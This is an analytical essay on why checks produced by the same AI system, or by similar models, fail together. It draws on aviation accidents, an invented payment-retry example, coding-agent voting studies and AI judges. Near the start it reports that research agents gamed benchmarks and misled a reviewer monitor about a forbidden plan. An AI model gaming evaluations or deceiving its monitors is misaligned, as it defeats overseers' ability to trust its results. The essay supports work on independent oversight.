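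A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, also worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it brought that version's Petri score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This result needs more caution than the others because the agent was working directly to improve the Petri score, whereas Petri was an independent test in the main experiment.

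Some agents cheated. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent, which Chen and colleagues excluded. Some cases involved more than one kind:

| Kind of cheating | Cases |
|---|---|
| Submitting an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Making training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
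| Misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan | 8 |

Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became the reported method. As with METR's figures, the count includes only cheating the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

### Why both can be right

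Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that avoid the problem Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute describe, so their results don't refute the Institute's argument. They cite Bowkis and colleagues and explain that they used fixed benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgement, to decide whether a method worked. Their agents could improve a proxy, but Bowkis and colleagues are asking how anyone would know what the proxy implies about a much more capable model in the real world.

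People answered the fuzzy part of that question before the agents started, by choosing the ten problems and the benchmarks for each. Those choices mattered because when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues made the agents look for more original methods. The new methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in the Petri tests they did much better on one problem and worse on another. A good benchmark score was useful evidence, but it didn't always predict the model's behavior elsewhere.

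The two papers may still support different views of how much safety research AI can take over soon. Agents could do much of the remaining work if most of it involves known failures with good tests, but they would have no target to work towards if the main danger comes from failures nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach. Bowkis and colleagues add that even apparently crisp work involves judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for.

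Following the improved models for longer would give better evidence. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, which would make each experiment much slower than their 30-minute training runs.

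## When the same system produces the error and the checks

A second source can't confirm a reading that it got from the first. This happened on Aeroperú Flight 603, a Boeing 757 that crashed into the Pacific on the night of 2 October 1996, killing all 70 people on board. The pilots doubted their altimeters and asked an air traffic controller for their altitude. The controller read out a figure that the aircraft's own faulty system had sent to the radar screen.

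### Aeroperú 603

Static ports are small openings that let an aircraft's instruments measure outside air pressure. Altimeters convert this pressure into a height, and airspeed indicators also depend on it. In Lima, maintenance staff covered static ports on the aircraft used for Aeroperu Flight 603 with masking tape before polishing it, then left the tape on. The captain missed the tape on his inspection. The pilot James Albright notes in *Case Study Aeroperu 603* that the ports are about 15 feet above the ground and that the tape was the same colour as the surface around them.

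The aircraft had three sets of altitude and airspeed indicators. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US accident investigation agency, the captain's and first officer's sets had separate computers, probes and static ports. The standby set had its own probe and ports and worked directly from air pressure. This arrangement protects a crew if one computer or probe fails, but the tape affected all three sets.

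Peter Ladkin, who published a running analysis of the accident in 1996 and 1997, explained that each set had ports on both sides of the fuselage, connected by an open tube, so tape on the left side alone would degrade all three sets. Investigators had recovered the left side with tape over its three ports but had not found the right side.

A partly blocked port lets air through slowly, so the readings lag behind the aircraft and are too low in a climb and too high in a descent. When the aircraft hit the sea, the captain's instruments showed about 9,500 feet and 450 knots.

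The first officer noticed that the altimeters had stuck within seconds of takeoff. Over the next half hour, the crew repeatedly compared their readings with the controller's, as the cockpit recording that Albright reproduces shows:

| Time | Crew's instruments | Controller's altitude | Controller's ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:46 a.m. | 4,000 ft | 4,000 ft | – |
| 12:47 a.m. | 7,000 ft | 7,000 ft | – |
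| 12:51 a.m. | 12,000 ft, 230 knots | 12,000 ft | 310 knots |
| 12:58 a.m. | 350 knots | 10,700 ft | 280 knots |
| About 1:04 a.m. | Above 9,000 ft, 370 knots | 10,000 ft | 220 knots |
| 1:10 a.m. | 9,700 ft, 370 knots | 9,700 ft | – |

The altitudes broadly matched because the controller's figure came from the transponder, which transmits the aircraft's own altitude reading. The ground speed came from tracking the aircraft's position on radar, which didn't depend on the static ports. The same controller was therefore giving the crew false confirmation of their altitude and good evidence that their airspeed reading was wrong. By 1:04 a.m., the indicated airspeed was 370 knots and the ground speed was 220, a difference that would have required a headwind of at least 150 knots.

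The aircraft also had a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the surface below. It sent its readings to the ground proximity warning system. *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the Peruvian investigation, reports that both systems worked normally in tests after the accident. Starting at 1:02 a.m., a recorded voice repeated "Too low, terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds. The warning returned at 1:10 and continued until the aircraft hit the water.

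The captain took these warnings as false because they contradicted the altimeter, which the controller had corroborated several times. False alarms also made them easier to dismiss. An overspeed warning sounded while the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain called the stall warning "fictitious", although it was genuine. Albright adds that the pilots discounted the terrain warning because they were over the sea, although it sounds over water too. He asked three AI systems whether it could sound over water, and all three said no. The manual for an enhanced version of the warning system shows they were wrong.

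Ladkin relayed an early press account that said the crew was flying back at 1,500 feet on the radio altimeter until the controller's figure of 9,000 feet persuaded the captain to descend. But the official investigation listed the captain's failure to use the radio altimeters as a contributing cause. In both accounts, the controller's figure helped convince him that he had plenty of height.

The crew might have been better off if the controller had given them no altitude. They would then have weighed the terrain warning only against altimeters they had already seen stick. This is an inference, and the false alarms alone might still have confused them.

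### Tracing each check to its source

Engineers can find false confirmations like this one by drawing each check channel back to its source. The following method is inferred from the accident and does not come from its investigators:

1. Write down the claim, such as "the aircraft is at 9,700 feet".
2. For each check channel, draw a line back through everything that produced it, until the line reaches a physical measurement or a person who saw the thing directly.
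3. Choose an error that could make the claim false, such as blocked static ports, and mark where it enters the drawing.
4. Cross out every channel whose line passes through that point. If any of the remaining lines meet upstream, count them as one.

For the altitude of Flight 603, the drawing gives this result:

| Channel | Route from the source | Unaffected by blocked static ports? |
|---|---|---|
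| Captain's altimeter | Static ports, then a computer | No |
| First officer's altimeter | Static ports, then another computer | No |
| Standby altimeter | Static ports directly | No |
| Controller's altitude | Static ports, then the transponder | No |
| Radio altimeter | Radio echo from the sea | Yes |
| Terrain warning | Radio echo from the sea, then the warning computer | Yes |

A crew that counted channels would have found four indicating a safe altitude and two contradicting them. But the four channels shared one source and the two shared another, so the sources were evenly split.

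Two conflicting sources don't show which one is right, but the crew had other evidence. The altimeters had stuck at takeoff, and the controller's ground speed contradicted the airspeed, which also depended on the static ports. The stall warning, which used angle-of-attack vanes, contradicted the overspeed warning. Radar tracking, the vanes and the radio echo were independent sources of evidence against the static ports.

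The result depends on the error chosen in step 3. If the captain's computer had failed, the first officer's altimeter would have been a good check on the captain's. The three sets provided redundancy against failures that the designers had kept from affecting more than one set, but they did not provide it against the tape.

A shared input can also be harmless. In the enhanced warning system, the terrain alert begins at 500 feet if the airspeed is 190 knots and at 1,000 feet if it is 250 knots. If the system on Flight 603 worked the same way, a falsely high airspeed would have made the warning sound earlier. The drawing shows which parts of the system an error can reach, but someone still has to work out its effect.

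The investigators made recommendations on both the tape and the false confirmation. The NTSB recommended that airlines use conspicuous covers with warning flags on static ports. The Peruvian investigators recommended that controllers practise in the role of the pilot to learn what kinds of information could confuse a crew.

### One AI writes the change and everything that checks it

Software can have the same problem when one AI system writes both a program and the evidence that the program works. This example is invented.

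An online shop loses sales when its bank responds slowly. An engineer asks an AI system to make the shop retry failed card payments. The AI system assumes a payment has failed if the bank doesn't answer within ten seconds. But sometimes the bank has already charged the card and only its answer is late, so the retry charges the customer a second time.

The same AI system writes the tests and the log messages, and reviews the change. After customers complain, it also writes the incident summary. All of this looks reassuring:

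| Channel | Content | How the mistaken assumption gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | All pass | The simulated bank never charges a card when it answers late |
| Log messages | "Payment failed, retrying", then "Payment succeeded" | The program logs every late answer as a failure |
| Review | "The tests cover retries" | The review relies on the change and its tests |
| Incident summary | "The bank was slow, but retries recovered the payments" | The summary relies on the logs |
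| Bank's record | Some orders have two charges | It doesn't |

The engineer's approval may not be a separate check either. If the engineer read only the AI's review before approving the change, the approval also depends on the AI system.

Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders in a week. The bank answers late on 300 of them, and in 200 of those cases it has already charged the card. The shop's log contains 10,000 successful payments, one for each order, so everything seems to balance. The bank's record contains 10,200 charges:

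bank's charges − successful payments in the log = 10,200 − 10,000 = 200

This is a residual test, like the ones engineers use on sensors. It works here because both records are counts of the same thing. The difference alone doesn't explain the fault, but an engineer who looks up the 200 extra charges will find that each one followed a late answer.

One outside measurement can be worth more than several checks that share an error. Suppose one in ten such changes has a flaw of this kind, and a sound change always passes every check. Once the AI system has misunderstood the bank, its own four checks always pass as well. The comparison with the bank misses 5 percent of these flaws. For contrast, imagine four separate checks, each of which misses 30 percent. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a change is flawed after passing:

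| Checks passed | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Four that share the misunderstanding | 10% |
| The same four, plus the bank's record | 0.6% |
| Four separate checks | 0.09% |

For the third row, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9). The four shared checks don't affect the result because they pass whether or not the flaw is present.

These figures are a worst case, because real checks rarely share every error. If the AI system had misspelled a variable's name, its tests would probably have failed, because running the code would have exposed the mistake. A test compares the program's output with the answer the test's writer expected, so AI-written tests are much better at catching slips than at catching a misunderstanding of what the program should do. A fresh copy of the AI system might still flag the assumption about late answers if someone asked it to review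 the change without showing it the original conversation.

The engineer can easily lose the outside measurement by accident, for example by asking the AI system to write the program that compares the two records. The AI system might treat two charges for one order as a duplicated row and delete one before counting. The program would then report 10,000 charges and a difference of zero. To avoid this, the engineer could read the total directly from the bank's statement.

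### Cloud-OpsBench and the wrong port

In the payments example, the AI system wrote misleading checks. An AI system can also create misleading evidence while it investigates a fault. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the failures of AI agents that diagnose cloud software.

Riddell and colleagues gave their models a fixed set of alerts, but Wang and colleagues wanted to test how agents gather evidence for themselves. The researchers caused 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. Both ran on Kubernetes, software that manages services across many machines. After confirming each fault, they ran 12 diagnostic tools on the system and saved the results.

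An agent starts with only a description of the symptom. It chooses a tool and a target, receives the saved result, and decides what to look at next. Because the results are saved, every agent can investigate exactly the same incident. This is hard to do on a live system, where the same fault can look different each time. Shop cases have an average of 599 saved results each, and ticket system cases have 1,708.

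Wang and colleagues scored the agent's evidence as well as its answer. For each case, annotators listed the facts that would establish the cause, about three on average, and the tool results that could establish each fact. An investigation counted as complete if the agent had collected enough of this evidence to connect the symptom to the fault.

Eleven models took the test, with up to 20 steps per case. The best model on the shop, GLM-5.1, named both the right component and the right fault in 78 percent of cases. The best on the ticket system was GPT-5, with 68 percent. Correct answers and complete evidence often came apart, as these results for the shop show:

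| Model | Correct diagnosis | Complete evidence | Correct, but evidence incomplete | Evidence complete, but diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 9.2% | 21.7% |

The researchers audited 100 correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed from evidence that also fitted other causes. In the other five, it found a valid route that the annotators had missed.

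Whether a system stops early depends partly on how designers organise the investigation. GLM-5.1 collected complete evidence in 38 percent of ticket-system cases when it worked in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and in 81 percent when it worked inside Codex, a program for running coding agents. Accuracy rose much less, from 55 to 67 percent.

Wang and colleagues also read a selection of records in which the agent got the diagnosis wrong, and grouped the failures into four kinds that can overlap:

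- **Evidence grounding:** The agent finds useful evidence but misreads it or gives it too little weight. It may treat a failed component's missing logs as an absence of evidence, when the silence is itself a clue.
- **Search control:** The agent settles on the first plausible cause, or keeps making queries after it has seen decisive evidence.
- **Target resolution:** The agent blames the wrong component, such as a service that logged a database error instead of the database.
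- **Tool grounding:** The agent makes a faulty query, so it never gets the evidence it needs or gets a misleading result.

The researchers chose these records to show different kinds of failure, so they give no rates.

In one example of a misleading result, an agent checks whether a service is reachable but tries the wrong port (a numbered entry point through which a service accepts connections). The connection fails, and the agent treats the failure as a symptom of the incident and uses it to support a wrong diagnosis. The tool accurately reported a real failure, but the connection failed only because the agent used the wrong port.

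Another case in the study shows why the mistake is hard to spot. A service in the ticket system was trying to reach its database on port 34001, but the database was available on port 3306. The agent tried the service's address, failed to connect, and correctly concluded that the service had the wrong port. But it never looked up which port the database used. The connection would also have been refused if the agent itself had used the wrong port, so its evidence did not fully establish its answer.

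The tracing method follows the failed connection back to a port number that the agent chose, so the result can't count as a separate check on the agent's theory. A reviewer who sees only "connection refused" in the incident summary would miss this. The reviewer also needs to see the query and where the port number came from.

The agent or an engineer could often expose the mistake with a control test, trying the same port on a healthy copy of the service. If that connection also fails, the original failure is weak evidence about the incident. This remedy is an inference that Wang and colleagues did not test.

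People can also produce misleading evidence in this way. The repair shop that miscalibrated Lion Air 610's sensor probably did so by setting a switch wrongly. An AI agent may make many such measurements in a few minutes, and an engineer might read only the conclusion.

Agents that look separate can also share a source through their instructions. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave three models records of GPT-5's successful investigations of incidents with similar reported symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 70 to 79 percent on the shop but fell from 58 to 56 percent on the ticket system. An engineer who asked all three models for a diagnosis would get three opinions that drew on GPT-5's earlier work. If a past incident had the same symptoms but a different cause, its record could mislead all three.

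The benchmark itself was checked fairly independently of the model that helped build it. Gemini 3 Pro planned the faults and drafted their descriptions, and two older Gemini models were among those tested. But the researchers accepted a fault only if it showed up in a running system, and they rejected 46 of 800 plans. Two people experienced in running such systems also audited the lists of required evidence, which led to changes in 9.4 percent of the lists.

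### How much Claude writes, and who checks it

At AI companies, one family of models may already produce much of the work and some of the evidence about it. Anthropic says its model Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, 2026), and human code review has become the bottleneck.

If people carefully review all of that code, the 80 percent figure alone isn't alarming, because their review is a separate channel. But a company short of human reviewers has a reason to let AI do more of the reviewing. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know how often Claude both writes a change and provides the main check on it.

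The separate shares don't answer this. Suppose Claude writes 80 percent of changes and is the only reviewer of 50 percent. The second figure is invented. The share for which it does both must then lie between these limits:

lowest overlap = 80% + 50% − 100% = 30%

highest overlap = the smaller of 80% and 50% = 50%

The company could reduce the overlap to 30 percent by sending as much of the human-written code as possible to Claude and saving its human reviewers for Claude's code. If it did the opposite, Claude would have written every change that it reviewed alone.

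The same problem would arise if a company used its own AI models to measure how much of its research those models do. In an invented example, a model reads the company's research records and estimates that AI led 25 percent of the work in August, up from 1 percent in February.

A model that overestimates AI's contribution could inflate the 25 percent. But a steady bias of that kind would not easily explain such a large rise unless the rating model or the records it rated also changed. The direction of the trend would therefore probably be more reliable than the 25 percent figure.

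People could check such ratings by rating a small random sample of the same work without seeing the model's scores. With 200 items and a true share of 25 percent, the sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way, which is small enough to show whether the figure should be closer to 10 percent or to 25. Raters from outside the company would make the check more independent, as long as they read the original records and not a model's summaries of them.

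Other organisations have measured some of what Claude can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. But Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies. That makes outside access to the underlying records more important.

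### Whether the difference is one of kind or degree

Aeroperú 603 shows that a physical fault can also produce its own false confirmation. AI errors differ from such faults in how far they can spread and how hard that spread is to trace.

On the 757, blocked static ports could affect only the equipment that used their pressure, and Boeing's engineers had diagrammed the connections. Ladkin worked from a diagram of the pipes and an early report that tape had covered the left-side ports. By 7 November 1996, about five weeks after the crash, he could explain how one blockage had affected all three sets of instruments. He also knew that the blockage couldn't affect the radio altimeter, because no pipe connected it to the static ports.

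The channels an AI system can affect are not fixed. They include any whose text it writes, selects or summarises, and they can change from week to week. Some of this influence leaves no trace. For example, an engineer might ask an AI system what an alarm means and then write an incident report in their own words. The report will carry the engineer's name, so a colleague who sees that it agrees with the AI's diagnosis may mistake it for an independent second opinion.

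Diagrams of machines also leave out shared causes, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The drawing of the 757 showed the pipes but not the maintenance worker who put tape on several ports in one job.

AI tools also leave some records of their involvement. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounts for 4.5 percent of public commits on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. A commit is a saved set of changes, and counting these is possible only because many commits carry some sign of the tool that made them. But a commit record shows who or what submitted the code, not whether the code, its tests and its log messages all rest on the same mistaken assumption about a bank.

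The evidence suggests that the two settings differ greatly, but in degree rather than in kind. Engineers can trace shared causes in both, but with a machine they can often start from an existing drawing. With AI, an organisation has to keep an equivalent record as the work happens, showing which system wrote, chose or summarised each piece of evidence and what that system had read beforehand. Reconstructing this record after an incident would be slow and probably incomplete.

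The organisation can also keep at least one important channel out of the AI's control. For example, the AI might be allowed to read the bank's record or the raw telemetry, but not to change it or decide which parts people see. Engineers would still have to look at that channel themselves from time to time.

Anyone who asks the AI system to draw the connections should be careful. Boeing's diagram existed before the tape went on, and the tape couldn't alter it. An AI system that traces its own involvement may leave out a connection because of the same misunderstanding that caused the original error, so someone needs to compare its drawing with records it didn't write.

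## Whether several AI copies can outvote an error

Engineers often guard against a bad sensor by fitting three and going with the majority. An organisation can do the same with AI by asking three systems for a diagnosis and acting on the answer that at least two give. This works well if the systems make unrelated mistakes. But AI models share many mistakes, even when different companies built them, so a vote removes fewer errors than it would if the systems failed independently.

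### Two out of three

Suppose each of three systems is wrong 5 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, and any two that are wrong give the same wrong answer. The vote fails when two or three of them are wrong:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Voting cuts the error rate to about a seventh of what it was. Now suppose half of each system's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a misleading alert that they all read. This is a common-cause failure. It produces three wrong answers together, 2.5 percent of the time, and no vote can help. The remaining errors still occur separately, at 2.5 percent per system, so the total is:

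P(vote fails) = 0.025 + 0.975 × (3 × 0.025² × 0.975 + 0.025³) = 2.7%

Adding voters barely helps, because the shared errors set a floor:

| Share of errors with a common cause | One system | Three systems | Five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Half | 5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Voting also works only if the systems are right more often than wrong. The best model in Riddell and colleagues' study gave a wrong first diagnosis in 69 percent of MicroSS cases. Three independent systems with that error rate would fail to produce a correct majority 77 percent of the time.

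### Two frozen sensors against a working one

XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008. All seven people on board died. The crew was checking the leased aircraft before XL Airways returned it to its owner.

The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them during preparations for repainting and later froze, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the accident. *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008) reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck until the flight ended.

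An A320 normally stops its pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. The two frozen sensors disabled this protection. The French investigators, the BEA, found that the crew didn't know about the ice and lost control during low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Someone who is checking a protection has to be ready for it to fail, but BEA investigators wrote in the 2011 paper *Hands across the sea* that the crew was demonstrating the protection rather than checking it.

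A later incident on the closely related A321 shows how two frozen sensors can outvote a working one. Germany's accident investigators describe it in an interim report, BFU (2015). On 5 November 2014, an A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, when sensors 1 and 2 froze at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The flight computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers used only those two.

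Simple algebra explains why this test favours the pair. If two sensors read a and the third reads b, then:

average = (2a + b) / 3

The third sensor is two thirds of the gap away from the average, while each of the others is one third away. The third sensor therefore reaches the threshold first, even if it is the only one that works.

The angle at which the stall protection activates gets lower as the aircraft flies faster. Fifteen minutes after takeoff, it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, slightly below the angle the computers were calculating from the frozen sensors. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain pulled his stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected the third sensor.

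The vote then misled people as well, because the aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3. In messages to the crew, technicians on the ground suggested looking at the sensor values and, if necessary, switching off the unit that processed sensor 3. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed. Later the technicians reviewed the values and wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the trouble began, the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2. They no longer had to hold the stick back, and they landed safely.

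All three sensors had the same part number, so the aircraft had redundancy without diversity. Ice can easily affect every sensor of one type, as it apparently did with all three airspeed probes on Air France 447. A maintenance error can also affect them all, as it did on Aeroperú 603 when workers left tape over the static ports.

Nuclear regulators plan for shared failures in software, because identical programs on separate computers contain identical bugs. Under a 1993 policy of the NRC's commissioners, a company proposing a digital safety system must assume that a common failure occurs and analyse its effect on each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function or another function that can take its place. The company must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable the alternative.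 Operators must also have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and differ from them in design. In 2023 the commissioners widened the policy to let companies use risk analysis to justify other measures.

Under the policy, anyone who claims that two systems will fail separately must prove it. A team that uses several AI models to check each other could adopt the same rule, although this is an inference, since the policy wasn't written for AI diagnosis.

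### Forty-eight programs and the wrong circle

Software engineers have also tried voting. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 students at two universities. Working without communicating, each student wrote a program to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

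In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They ran 23 combinations of a model and a coding tool, such as Claude Code or Codex, and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran these programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

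Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate.

The study's totals are consistent with 18 programs sharing a fault that appears on the same 419 inputs, and two others sharing a fault that appears on ten more. These two faults would account for all 429 joint failures.

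The larger fault is a mistake in geometry. Part of the specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

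Changing the tool or the programming language often didn't remove this mistake. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was the only tool whose accepted programs had no failures.

The circle fault also shows how programs can fail together without copying each other. Almost every program handles almost every input correctly, so the average failure rate is only 0.04 percent. At that rate, a majority of three programs should almost never be wrong. But on the 419 hard inputs, 18 of the 48 programs (37.5 percent) fail, and the voting formula then gives a three-program vote a 32 percent chance of failure.

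Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. Voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The second row of this table is calculated from the reconstruction above:

| Programs | Mean failures, one program | Mean failures, three voting | Reduction |
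|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 387 | 131 | 66% |
| Without the worst one | 173 | 123 | 29% |

Protection against a very bad program is still useful, because a buyer may not know which program is the bad one. The worst program, with a failure rate of about 1 percent, had roughly a 12 percent chance of passing all 200 acceptance tests, compared with 92 percent for a program with only the circle fault.

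The ten remaining joint failures probably come instead from the specification, which is ambiguous about how to compare angles. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro compare them differently from the reference program. Such differences count as errors only if one accepts the reference program's interpretation.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A broader study, covering more than one specification, also found shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if failures were independent.

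Three-program votes achieved 43 percent of the possible improvement overall, and five-program votes achieved 44 percent. The choice of model mattered most:

| What the three programs had in common or varied | Improvement achieved when it was the same | Improvement achieved when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

The figure fell to 24 percent with five programs from the same model. Asking one model to try again in another style is easy, but it seems to add little independence.

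No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability score of 0.98, and its strongest pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A team with one clearly better model may therefore do better to use it alone than to let weaker models outvote it.

Counting different symptoms can also exaggerate how much the underlying mistakes differ. On one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, yet most came from the same flawed approach. The programs had to work out how values on a grid were connected, but many relied instead on overall quantities such as the grid's size.

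The researchers also report that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Their overlap score rose from 2.04 to 3.39. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the score tends to grow with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. They didn't test the largest frontier models, which may share fewer mistakes or make fewer overall.

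### When two wrong diagnoses match

A diagnosis can be wrong in many ways, so agreement between two systems ought to be good evidence that they are right. Suppose three systems, roughly like the best model on MicroSS, each choose from 50 possible causes and are right 31 percent of the time. If they err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly, at least two will match in 26 percent of incidents, and the matching answer will be right in 89 percent of those cases. Engineers could act on the matches and investigate the other incidents themselves.

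That calculation fails if wrong answers cluster, and they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong on a multiple-choice question:

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

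Suppose the three systems pick the same plausible but wrong cause often enough that their wrong answers match 42 percent of the time. At least two systems will now agree in about 66 percent of incidents, but when they do, their shared answer will be right only about 35 percent of the time, which is hardly better than asking one system. The 42 percent figure comes from exam questions, and nobody has shown that it applies to diagnoses, but the example shows how much a vote's reliability depends on whether the wrong answers match.

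On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture.

Some of this agreement may be harmless, because when the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. But errors in the key can't easily explain why one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A different company name is therefore weak evidence of a different model.

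### An AI reviewer that shares the mistake

Organisations often use a second AI as a reviewer instead of a voter. Shared errors are still a problem, because a reviewer tends to approve a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, grading other models against the judges' own answers. Models less accurate than the judge were graded too high, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge were graded too low, because the judge couldn't credit right answers to questions it had got wrong.

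Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how similarity affects these judgements. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of questions with four options. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64 percent and will choose the same wrong answer on about 1 percent, so they will agree by chance on about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.42. The measure in the study also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

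Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

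In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The studies used different tasks and measures, and both tested models that are now well behind the best systems, so the trend among those systems is uncertain. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that their correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

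### How many voices three models are worth

When people average several estimates, such as forecasts, a formula gives the number of independent estimates that would do as well. Suppose each of N estimates has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is:

(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of independent estimates would have variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives:

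effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this approaches a limit of 1/ρ:

| Correlation between errors | 3 voices | 10 voices | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

The bottom row comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters. The paper gives the three models an effective number of about 1.3, but the formula gives about 1.2 for three models and approaches 1.3 only as more such models are added.

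Some of the questions resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the answers. Leaving out 154 questions on which all three models were very confident and right raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

The correlation still overstates how far the models share mistakes in reasoning. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Luck in the outcome therefore affects all the forecasters in the same way. Imagine that every event has a true chance of 50 percent, and that two forecasters miss this figure by unrelated random amounts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their mistakes have nothing in common, but the correlation between their errors is:

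0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcome and 0.04 is the variance of each forecaster's own mistakes.

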